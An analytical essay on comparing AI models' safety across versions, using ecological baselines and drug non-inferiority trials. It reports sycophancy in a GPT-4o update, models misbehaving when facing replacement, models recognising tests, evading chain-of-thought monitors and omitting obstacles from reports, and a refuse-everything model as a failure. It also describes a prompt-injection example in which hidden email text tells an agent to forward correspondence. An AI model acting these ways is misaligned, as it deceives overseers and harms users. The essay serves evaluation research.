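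Comparison is still possible, since ecologists also compare a damaged stream with reference sites elsewhere. An earlier model is better understood as a reference site than as a younger version of the new model. The two models can differ in design as long as they are used for the same purpose. A hospital that replaces an infusion pump with one of a completely different design can still ask whether its patients are safer, because the new pump does the same job.

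### Where departure and harm come apart

Departure from an original state is a poor measure of harm for a model that refuses everything. Such a model would differ from every earlier version as much as a model can, yet its violation rate of zero would make it the safest version ever released by that measure. It would also be useless to a nurse who needs to check a dose. Ecological measures tend to avoid mistaking the absence of harmful things for health because they count the life that ought to be present. A poisoned lake contains no invasive fish, but it scores badly because the native fish are missing too.

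Developers guard against the problem by also measuring helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues used a grading scheme that gives a bare refusal the lowest of four helpfulness marks. In training, they multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.1 scored only 0.1. OpenAI plots Astra's safe handling of harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improved on both. If one had improved and the other had worsened, the chart could not have shown which change mattered more.

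A more capable successor with the same violation rate is a harder case, because the score gives no warning. Anthropic asked its models to carry out 112 harmful tasks on a computer, such as unauthorised surveillance. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each refused 85.71%, which is equivalent to 96 tasks refused and 16 accepted. But computer use was among the areas where Mythos 5.1 had improved most over its predecessor. A refusal rate does not reflect how well a model performs the tasks it accepts. The quantity that matters to victims is closer to this product:

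expected harm = harmful requests × share accepted × share of those completed × average harm per completed task

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 requests and that both versions accept 14%. If the old version completes 30% of the tasks it accepts and the new one completes 60%, they finish 42 and 84 tasks respectively, so the harm doubles at the same violation rate. To get back to 42, the developer would have to halve that rate to 7%. A more capable model may therefore need a lower violation rate than its predecessor to keep the risk the same. These figures are invented, and Anthropic did not estimate how much harm either version would do.

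The last factor in the product can also fall. Yuan and colleagues graded the severity of unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risks. They found a moderate or high risk of harm in 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers and 14.7% of GPT-5's. With the same number of unsafe answers, GPT-5 would therefore have given only about a third as many serious ones. In the matched pair of models, the new training method produced slightly more violations on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but the researchers think the extra ones were probably minor. Risk can therefore fall even when the violation rate rises, and it can rise or fall when the rate stays the same.

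Sometimes an earlier model has no score to compare with. An AI agent that reads email and acts on its user's behalf is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the material the agent processes, such as invisible text in a message telling it to forward the past month's correspondence. An early chatbot that only wrote replies could not have forwarded anything, so nobody measured whether it would. Giving the chatbot a perfect score would be misleading, because it would treat being unable to forward email as equivalent to resisting the attack.

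For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic published the results of a test built from attacks that people had submitted in public competitions. An attacker with up to 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5. On this test, Fable 5.1 is much safer than its predecessor, but it still carries a risk that a chatbot that could only write did not have. Comparing Fable 5.1 with such a chatbot on written answers alone would leave that risk out, so a limit on acceptable harm is more useful here than a comparison with any earlier model. Novel ecosystems present a similar problem because they have no historical counterpart.

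### Choosing a standard without an original

A defender of the analogy can reply that ecologists stopped looking for a perfect original state. They can use the least disturbed condition or the best attainable condition as a reference, and neither has to be natural or ideal. On this view, the objections so far refute only a naive version of the idea, and AI developers can choose a reference as ecologists do.

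This is a good reply, and it leads to comparisons a developer might otherwise miss. On the harmful computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 matched its direct predecessor, so comparing only those two would show no decline. But Anthropic's Opus 5 had refused 93.75%, about nine more of the 112 tasks than Mythos 5.1. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because testers averaged Opus 5's results with and without extended reasoning. Still, they suggest that Anthropic could have achieved a higher refusal rate.

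However, the best available standard may not come from any one model. When the harmful requests involved writing code, the order was reversed: Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of them and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. A developer could build a reference from the best score on each test, but it might describe a combination that no model has ever achieved, just as the Ontario hindcast describes a fish community that never lived there. Engineers would have to determine whether that combination is attainable, since the scores alone are not enough to tell.

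The reply also loses an advantage of the original idea. Ecologists have a reason to use a river's state before people altered it as a baseline, and that reason does not depend on anybody's preferences, even if they cannot recover that state exactly. A model has no comparable past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* treats the world before AI as one possible baseline, which is the nearest equivalent, but that is a state of society and not of a model. Any reference model must therefore be justified by the reasons for choosing it.

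A model's distance from a chosen reference also cannot replace a judgement about harm. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was harder to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 and less prone to risky behaviour on its own initiative, despite a few minor regressions. An engineer can use that comparison to see what changed between the two models, but a customer deciding whether to use the new one also needs to know how much risk remains.

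## What changes when old versions can be tested again

A developer who has kept a model's weights can run the old version again and give it today's tests, including tests nobody had thought of when the model was new. Ecologists can't do this with a stream as it was in 1800. They have to infer its condition from evidence such as old records, lake mud or, in hindcasting, the streams of today, and even excellent records contain only what somebody chose to measure at the time.

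Sediment cores are the closest thing ecologists have to an old model version that can be tested again, because a laboratory can apply a new method to old mud. But a core contains only the remains that happened to survive, while a copy of a model's weights is exact.

### What a developer can do with old weights

Suppose that in 2026 a developer writes its first test of whether its models encourage gambling. If it has kept its older models, it can run the test on the versions from 2024 and 2025 and find out whether the behaviour has been increasing. Otherwise, its first score will come from the current version, and its staff may come to treat that score as normal.

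When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it ran some of its current safety tests on the preceding models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of relying on the scores it had published when those models were new.

Old weights also allow a paired comparison, in which both versions answer the same prompts and the tester looks at where they differ. Take the invented versions 1 and 3 again, which commit 20 and 25 violations on 1,000 prompts. If the tester matches the results prompt by prompt, they might look like this:

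| Number of prompts (invented) | Version 3 safe | Version 3 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 safe | 973 | 7 |
| Version 1 violates | 2 | 18 |

The versions behave alike on 991 prompts, so only the nine where they differ help determine which is safer. The standard error of the difference is √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n, where b is the number of prompts that only the old version fails, c is the number that only the new version fails, and n is the total number of prompts. Here it is 0.30 percentage points, less than half the 0.66 that applied when the two sets of results were independent.

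With so few prompts, even pairing doesn't settle whether the versions differ in safety. If they were equally safe, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and nine tosses split at least as unevenly as seven to two about 18% of the time. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.09 points, and the half-point gap is more than five times the standard error. Without pairing, the gap would be a little over twice the standard error.

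Testing both versions on the same prompts helps because some prompts are hard for both. If the two versions failed on unrelated prompts, pairing their results would make almost no difference. A model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a careful tester runs it several times before concluding that a particular answer has changed.

Developers can run such comparisons on real work. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in simulation, using more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

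Finally, a developer can put an old version back into service. Ecologists can rarely bring back what was lost, even when they know exactly what it was, as with Lake Ontario's original salmon.

### How OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was sycophantic (it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear), shows both the value of a rollback (a return to an earlier version) and the weakness of the comparison that should have made it unnecessary. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which the company recognised as a safety concern.

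OpenAI's engineers try out many small changes to training separately, then combine the promising ones into one candidate. This candidate went through tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and through safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experts spent time talking to it. A small group of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

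Nearly all the results were good, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, which staff had been discussing as a risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the results, and it released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B test compared the update with its predecessor among real users and still gave the wrong answer, probably in part because of how the update was trained. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to earn approval by flattery will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval. When a test and the training miss the same problem, a larger trial only makes testers more confident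 in the wrong answer.

Testing each change separately didn't help either. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

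The restored version of GPT-4o was familiar, but not necessarily good. The release process had included no sycophancy test, so nobody could say how sycophantic that version was, only that users had not objected to it in the same way. OpenAI has since committed to adding such tests and to treating behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Testing each update for sycophancy would show whether the April update was a sudden jump or the last step in a gradual rise. OpenAI's account of the incident does not include these comparisons.

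### Who keeps old models and who can use them

Old versions can be tested again only if someone keeps their weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to file the transcripts with a report on the model's deployment.

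The company gave several reasons. Some users are attached to particular models, and some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. Its most speculative reason was that models might have interests of their own. The reason most relevant to baselines is that researchers still have much to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.

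In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise as a step beyond anything seen at other AI companies, but wanted practical ways for people to go on using the models. Storing weights is cheap, but the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models a company serves.

Most outsiders lose access to a model when it retires. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the models the company still serves and acknowledges that researchers lose retired ones for comparative studies. At the start of December 2026, the oldest Claude model still open to all customers through Anthropic's own API was Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Cloud companies that offer the models on their own platforms can set different retirement dates.

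Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception. Paying users can still talk to Opus 3 on the company's website, and researchers can apply to use it through the API. Anthropic said it intended to grant access liberally but did not commit to doing the same for other models.

In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's retirement date.

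| Model | End of general access through the developer's programming interface | Possible access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 5 January 2026 | Website for paying users; programming interface on request |
| GPT-4, March 2023 release | 26 March 2026 | Dedicated capacity in some cases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | None announced by Anthropic |
| GPT-5, August 2025 release | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | Dedicated capacity in some cases |
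| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 (scheduled) | None announced by Anthropic |

A company may also bring back an old model for reasons unrelated to testing. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time and preferred its manner (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the model's final retirement from ChatGPT for February 2026.

An outside researcher who thinks of a new test after a model has been retired is in much the same position as an ecologist, with only the records people happened to keep. Saved transcripts are more useful than saved scores because a new grader can mark old answers, but they can't show how the model would have answered a new prompt. Models with openly published weights avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy. For closed models, the ability to test old versions again belongs mostly to the developer,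 which also has the most to lose from an unfavourable comparison. A regulator or an independent institute could run these tests too if developers gave it continuing access to retired versions.

### What the weights leave out

Even a developer that has every model's weights cannot recreate its past systems from them, because weights are only one part of a deployed system. Anthropic's promise covers weights and a report on each model's deployment, with no mention of the system prompts, filters and tools around the model. A test of a 2024 model behind 2026 filters measures a combination that no user encountered in 2024.

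The settings for running a model can disappear too. Testers often fix the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to make results easier to repeat. Anthropic removed this setting and two similar ones from the October 2026 version of its programming interface. Requests that include them now return an error, so a 2024 test procedure that set the temperature to zero will not run there without changes.

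An old model that is tested again no longer faces its past users and attackers. It faces today's tricks, including some that criminals invented after its release. Its score shows how safe it would be now, which may be quite different from how safe it was when it was released.

For most decisions about an update, it is more useful to know how safe the old version would be now than how safe it was in the past. A developer deciding whether to replace version 1 with version 2 is choosing which one should serve this year's users, so last year's attackers don't matter. But someone asking whether the public was safer in 2024 needs records from that year, such as incident reports and logs, which stored weights cannot replace.

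It can also be hard to tell which version people were using. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while people who used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex or ChatGPT Work still had the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the update, distinguishes the two by month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published later that year, covers an October update to two more models that kept their names. Month labels help, but a researcher who writes only that "GPT-5.6 Sol" gave a harmful answer in August still hasn't said which product it was in.

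### When the same weights gave worse answers

Comparing weights can miss faults like the three behind the complaints about Claude in August and September 2025, which Anthropic's engineers explained that September. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

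The second fault disrupted word choice on some servers, so an answer in English might contain a stray Thai or Chinese character. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes caused wrong results when the system picked the most likely next words.

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements, followed by spot checks and a release to a small group. These checks did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to the engineers, was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a slip partway through an answer may not change the final score. The faults also produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, which made the complaints look unrelated. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the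 conversations that had gone wrong.

Engineers restored the service by correcting the routing and reversing the faulty changes, without changing the models. Rolling back to older weights would not have helped. Even a careful paired test of old and new weights would have found nothing wrong if it ran on a machine that worked properly.

The right baseline in such a case is the same version on a correctly working server. A provider can make this comparison by sending a fixed set of prompts to the live service every day and checking the answers against those from a reference machine. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. For safety, the daily set should include prompts that the filters should block, because tests of coding ability would not reveal a broken filter.

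### How the measuring instrument moves

A model's score can change even when the weights and the service stay the same, because people revise the tests. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data sets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from older reports with its latest ones. For example, less than three weeks after publishing its report on Astra, the company corrected the model's results on a set of health conversations because it had set up the original tests wrongly. On the same day, it announced that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it gave Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

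Rerunning an old model on a new test removes much of this problem, but testers' choice of new prompts can favour one model over the other. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. This was reasonable because earlier tests had become too easy to show progress, but a test made from one model's failures will make that model look bad.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. An old model and a new one are equally safe: each mishandles 500 of the same 10,000 real conversations, and 200 of those failures are shared. A tester makes a benchmark from the 500 conversations that the old model mishandled. If both models repeat their earlier behaviour, the old one scores 0% and the new one, which fails only on the 200 shared cases, scores 60%. If the tester had used the new model's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

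Real benchmarks are biased in the same direction, but less extremely. In one of Astra's jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), attacking programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which guards against Astra having been trained for the test but does not make the test fair to the older models.

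Tests with attackers that adapt to each model provide better evidence than a fixed test. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could read its answers and change their approach over several turns. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that robustness improved, although the fixed test alone could not measure by how much.

Developers also drop old tests. OpenAI stopped using two tests of prompt injection because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. On one of the tests it uses now, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The share that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, and scores on this test can't rise much further either.

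A test that every model passes can still reveal a decline, even though it can no longer show improvement. If five versions in a row score 99% and the sixth scores 94%, the developer learns that safety may have declined. Retiring easy tests removes some of the easiest ways to detect a safety regression. OpenAI keeps one such check by testing new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier periods.

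The software for running tests can also disappear. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its platform for customers' own tests, to close on 30 November 2026, and told customers how to move their tests elsewhere. A customer who did not move them in time would lose a baseline even if every model stayed available.

Over longer periods, the meaning of "safety" changes too. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from a common engineering definition, under which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that, for AI, the word has come to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and threats to humanity's existence, and milder harms, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They do not judge whether the change is for the better.

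OpenAI's treatment of sycophancy is an example of this widening. In April 2025 the company treated an over-agreeable personality as a matter of style that could not by itself stop a release. About a week after that month's update, it announced that such a personality should be enough to stop one. The standard rose, as it did among the Chatbot Arena voters. A wider definition can make the record look worse even when the models stay the same or improve, because testers now count failures they used to ignore.

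Retesting can separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the definition. A developer can score both the old and the new version under the old definition, and then both under the new one. If the purpose is to find out whether users are better protected today, today's rules should apply to both versions. It would be unfair to apply those rules to the old version when deciding whether the developer had kept to its own policy at the time.

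### Models that recognise a test

The same test can work differently on two versions of a model, because one may realise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Running the old version again cannot correct for this. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

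OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario "metagaming". Researchers can detect it when it appears in the model's chain of thought, the working notes it produces before it answers. But if a new version mentions tests less often than the old one, it may recognise fewer of them, or it may recognise just as many and write about them less often.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the card's main findings. The new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz expects tests to become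 more misleading and the challenge to grow, so he reads similar scores as a sign of lost ground.

Whether that is right depends on how much recognition changes behaviour. Let r be a model's violation rate when it does not suspect a test, s the share of tests it recognises, and k the fraction of violations that recognition prevents. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, then

measured violation rate = r × (1 − s × k)

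Suppose an old version recognises a quarter of the tests, a new version recognises half, and both score 3%. If recognition prevents every violation (k = 1), the real rates are 4% for the old version and 6% for the new one, so real violations have risen by half even though the score is unchanged. If recognition prevents only a tenth of violations (k = 0.1), the real rates are 3.08% and 3.16%, so they are nearly equal, like the scores.

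All of these values are invented. Anthropic has described the effect on Claude Sonnet 5 as modest so far, which would put k near the lower end for that model, but the effect may differ for GPT-6.2 Astra. The finding that signs of awareness have increased is evidence about s, but Mowshowitz's conclusion also depends on k being large or growing.

Testers can estimate k by comparing a model's behaviour on two forms of the same task, one obviously artificial and one as close as possible to ordinary work. They can also build tests from real tasks, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding work, so that the model sees fewer signs of a test. Both methods work better if testers also apply them to the old version, because a comparison depends on how much the two versions differ in their awareness of being tested.

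### Running old and new versions together

The best remedy for most of these problems is to test the old and new versions in the same period, with the same prompts, system prompt, tools and settings. Graders mark the answers in random order without knowing which version wrote them. Changes in the graders' mood, the marking rules or the test software then affect both versions' scores alike and largely cancel out in the comparison.

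When a test has to change, the old and new versions should overlap for a while, just as weather services run old and new thermometers side by side before switching. Suppose a developer's old grader found violations in 4% of version 1's answers, and a stricter new grader finds them in 5% of version 2's. If the new grader finds violations in 6% of version 1's answers, version 2 is safer, even though the rise from 4% to 5% looks like a decline in safety. OpenAI gave readers this kind of overlap for one model when it published Astra's results on both the original and the updated alignment tests.

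Testing both versions in the same set-up can be unfair to the older one. Engineers may have written the system prompt for the new version, and an older model may follow it badly. An old model that never learned to use tools will fail an agent test without being dangerous. One solution is to run two comparisons, one in which only the weights differ and one in which each version runs with the prompt and filters its users would get. The second shows what a switch would mean for users. If the two comparisons give different results, the developer knows that the set-up matters and can look for the part responsible.

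Published prompts are another difficulty because the new version may have been trained on them, while the old one, which finished training earlier, was not. The new version's better score could then reflect memorization. Testers can avoid this by using new prompts that neither version can have been trained on, provided they have not built those prompts from one version's mistakes.

The remedy also requires an old version to run, and a system that keeps learning while people use it may not leave one behind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are. CodeBot learns that giving way pleases users, and over thousands of conversations it refuses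 less. Nobody has attacked it and no engineer has released an update, so no particular event would prompt anyone to run a comparison.

The learning changes the same weights that make the model refuse, so its refusals have no special protection. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative discusses several responses, none of them fully developed. Developers could log what the system learns, or try to build models that keep safety behaviour in a separate part that does not change. Regulators could require a new assessment whenever a system differs by more than a set amount from the version that testers examined. That rule would need a stored copy of the examined version and a measure of difference that tracks harm. In January 2026, the initiative thought that learning of this kind at scale had not yet reached the leading models and might still be some way off.

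If a system learns from every conversation, a developer that saves copies of its weights would have to do so often enough to catch a dangerous change before many people encountered it. The developer would also have to run its tests on the saved copies, because the live system would learn from the tests too.

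## How small losses add up, and which comparison rules prevent it

A developer that keeps its old versions must decide which of them a new version has to match, and how closely. It can't reasonably insist that no score ever falls, because chance alone will lower some scores and a large benefit may justify a small loss. But if every update is allowed a small loss, the losses can add up. Medical researchers have written about this danger in drug trials since at least 2003.

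### How drug trials allow for a small loss

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Researchers may accept a slightly weaker drug because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Before the trial, they set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will still count as "no worse". Afterwards, they calculate the range of losses that fits the data. The new treatment passes only if the largest loss in that range is within the margin.

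The same test works for AI models. In the invented example with 10,000 shared prompts, version 1 commits violations on 2% of them and version 3 on 2.5%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.09 percentage points. At the usual 95% confidence level, the largest loss consistent with the data is about 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.09, or 0.65 points. With a margin of one point, version 3 counts as non-inferior to version 1, even though it is almost certainly less safe.

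A weaker rule is to pass any update for which testers found no significant harm. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) give an example in which an update's true loss on a score is 0.20, the allowed loss is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks the update only when the data clearly show an excessive loss would pass it 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test would pass it less than 0.1% of the time. Under the weaker rule, a smaller and noisier test makes a bad update more likely to pass.

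Even a proper margin protects patients less than one might expect. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins from 174 trials. In the 112 trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the standard treatment worked for 82% of patients on average, and the median margin allowed the new one to do 10 percentage points worse. They then simulated each trial 10,000 times to see how often a treatment that passed was really worse than the standard. Assuming that 69% of all candidates were worse, 56% of those that passed were worse in the median trial. That figure depends heavily on the assumption, but many inferior treatments passed under every assumption they tried.

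The loss can grow when the treatment that has just passed becomes the standard for the next trial, a decline statisticians call bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, points out that if researchers show that drug B is no worse than drug A, and later that C is no worse than B, nobody has checked how much of A's original benefit is left. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example in which four successive treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. The migraine article recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials against placebo.

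A non-inferiority trial can also succeed because its test is too insensitive to detect a difference between the two drugs. In an ordinary trial, the same flaw would keep researchers from showing that the new drug is better. *Through the looking glass* reports that the European Medicines Agency suggests adding a placebo group where possible, so that researchers can check whether the trial can tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. AI testers could do something similar by running a refusal test on a helpful-only model, which ought to fail it. If that model passes, the test can't support a claim that an update is no worse.

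Anything else that makes the two groups more alike also makes an inferior treatment more likely to pass as non-inferior. If 10% of patients end up taking the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. A filter that blocks most harmful prompts before they reach either of two AI models could hide a difference between their weights in the same way.

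The standard must also be well tested. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that the method presupposes a treatment with good evidence behind it. Similarly, finding that a new model is no worse than the last version provides little reassurance if nobody tested the last version properly.

### When a chain of acceptable updates ends somewhere unacceptable

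*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined whether bio-creep could affect medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration was then considering whether to let manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Updating software is much quicker and easier than changing a drug, so many small losses could build up sooner.

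Their study deals with classifiers that sort patients into those who have a disease and those who don't. It uses two measures: sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the classifier identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears. A new version is an acceptable update of an old one if no measure falls by more than the margin ε and at least one measure rises. If m<sub>k</sub> is the score on measure k, the conditions are

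m<sub>k</sub>(new) ≥ m<sub>k</sub>(old) − ε<sub>k</sub> for every k, and m<sub>k</sub>(new) > m<sub>k</sub>(old) for at least one k.

This seems reasonable for a single update, but the relation is not transitive. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann must be taller than Carl. "Acceptable update of" offers no such guarantee. Feng and colleagues used a margin of 0.05 and a series of proposals that each lose 0.025 on one measure and gain 0.0125 on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Starting from an invented score of 0.80 on both, the first four updates go like this:

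| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable update of the version before? | Acceptable update of version 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Yes | No |

After two updates, both measures are 0.0125 lower than at the start, although each update passed. After ten, both are 0.0625 lower, which is more than the margin.

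The definition permits much faster decline than this. An update can lose the whole margin ε on one measure as long as the other rises by any amount, so n updates can lose up to n × ε. With a margin of 0.05, ten updates could take sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.30. To limit the total loss over ten updates to 0.05 by shrinking the margin, a developer would need a margin of 0.005 per update and very large tests to detect losses that small.

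Two versions can even be acceptable updates of each other, as versions 0 and 1 in the table are. A company could switch between them forever and describe every switch as an approved improvement. This is a practical concern because companies have sometimes changed their products mainly to make it harder for competitors to compare against them.

### Six rules for approving updates

Feng and colleagues compared six rules for deciding which proposals to approve.

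| Rule | What a new version has to do |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | Nothing |
| Last-version rule | Be an acceptable update of the version now in use |
| First-version rule | Be an acceptable update of the version approved at the start |
| All-versions rule | Be an acceptable update of every version approved so far |
| All-versions rule with rewards | The same, but real improvements earn the developer more chances to test |
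| Never update | No new version can pass |

Any rule that relies on tests can approve a bad version by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad version and a developer proposes 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, assuming that the results are independent. The all-versions rule therefore sets an error allowance of at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in any stretch of 15 rounds. A bad approval is the approval of a version that is not an acceptable update of every version approved before it. Each new proposal uses up part of the allowance, which becomes available again when the proposal falls outside the 15-round window. If the allowance covered an unlimited period instead, the developer would gradually use it up and be unable to get anything approved.

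The version with rewards gives back some of the allowance whenever a new model is better than the previous "benchmark" on at least one measure and worse on none. Feng and colleagues tied the reward to benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could collect approvals by alternating between two versions.

### How the rules performed

They ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05. The table gives average sensitivity; specificity followed a similar pattern.

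| Rule | Steady decline, at the end | Ups and downs, at the end | Growing data, at the end | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Not reported | 0.711 | 0.958 | 0.922 |
| Last-version rule | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.956 | 0.840 |
| First-version rule | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.958 | 0.845 |
| All-versions rule | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.952 | 0.825 |
| All-versions rule with rewards | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.825 |
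| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.574 |

In the steady-decline simulation, the proposals followed the pattern of small losses and even smaller gains for 200 rounds. Under the last-version rule, nearly nine updates passed, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, and specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719. The final classifier would miss 73 more of every 1,000 sick patients than the original. Under the first-version and all-versions rules, only about one update passed, and both measures stayed near 0.78.

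The first-version rule did much worse when quality went up and down. Proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The first model scored only about 0.70, which later models could easily match, so about 42 updates passed, and many were worse than the version they replaced. Sensitivity ended at 0.749, compared with about 0.80 under the last-version and all-versions rules.

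The last-version rule, which had failed badly under steady decline, did slightly better than the others here. This is probably because both measures fell together in the bad periods, so a declining proposal improved neither measure and failed the second condition. Comparing a version with its predecessor can catch a decline in all measures at once but miss one in which they fall at different times.

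The simulations did not compare the last-version and all-versions rules on quite equal terms. Under the last-version rule, each test had a 5% chance of passing a bad proposal. The all-versions rule divided a total error allowance of 20% among about 15 rounds, or roughly 1.3% each, so its tests were stricter as well as more numerous. Feng and colleagues attribute the last-version rule's small advantage in the ups and downs to its more lenient tests. The simulations therefore can't fully separate the effect of comparing with more versions from the effect of demanding stronger evidence.

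### What caution costs

A rule that blocks bad updates also delays good ones. In the growing-data simulation, the developer kept retraining the same type of model on more patients, so its proposals generally improved. All the rules that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 0.95 or 0.96 by the end, but at different speeds. Averaged over the 40 rounds, sensitivity was 0.922 when every update was approved and 0.825 under the all-versions rule, which therefore missed 97 more cases for every 1,000 sick patients. Most of this difference came from requiring any test at all, since the average was already down to 0.840 under the last-version rule.

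The tested rules also differed only modestly when the proposals improved in large steps. Average sensitivity over the run was 0.790 with no test, 0.771 under the last-version rule and 0.753 under the all-versions rule. Adding rewards for real improvements raised the all-versions average to 0.757.

Approving every proposal did best in both simulations because nearly all of them were good, but a developer can't know that in advance. Under steady decline, the same policy would eventually have produced a useless classifier, so Feng and colleagues left it out of the results for that scenario.

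### When the best version keeps changing

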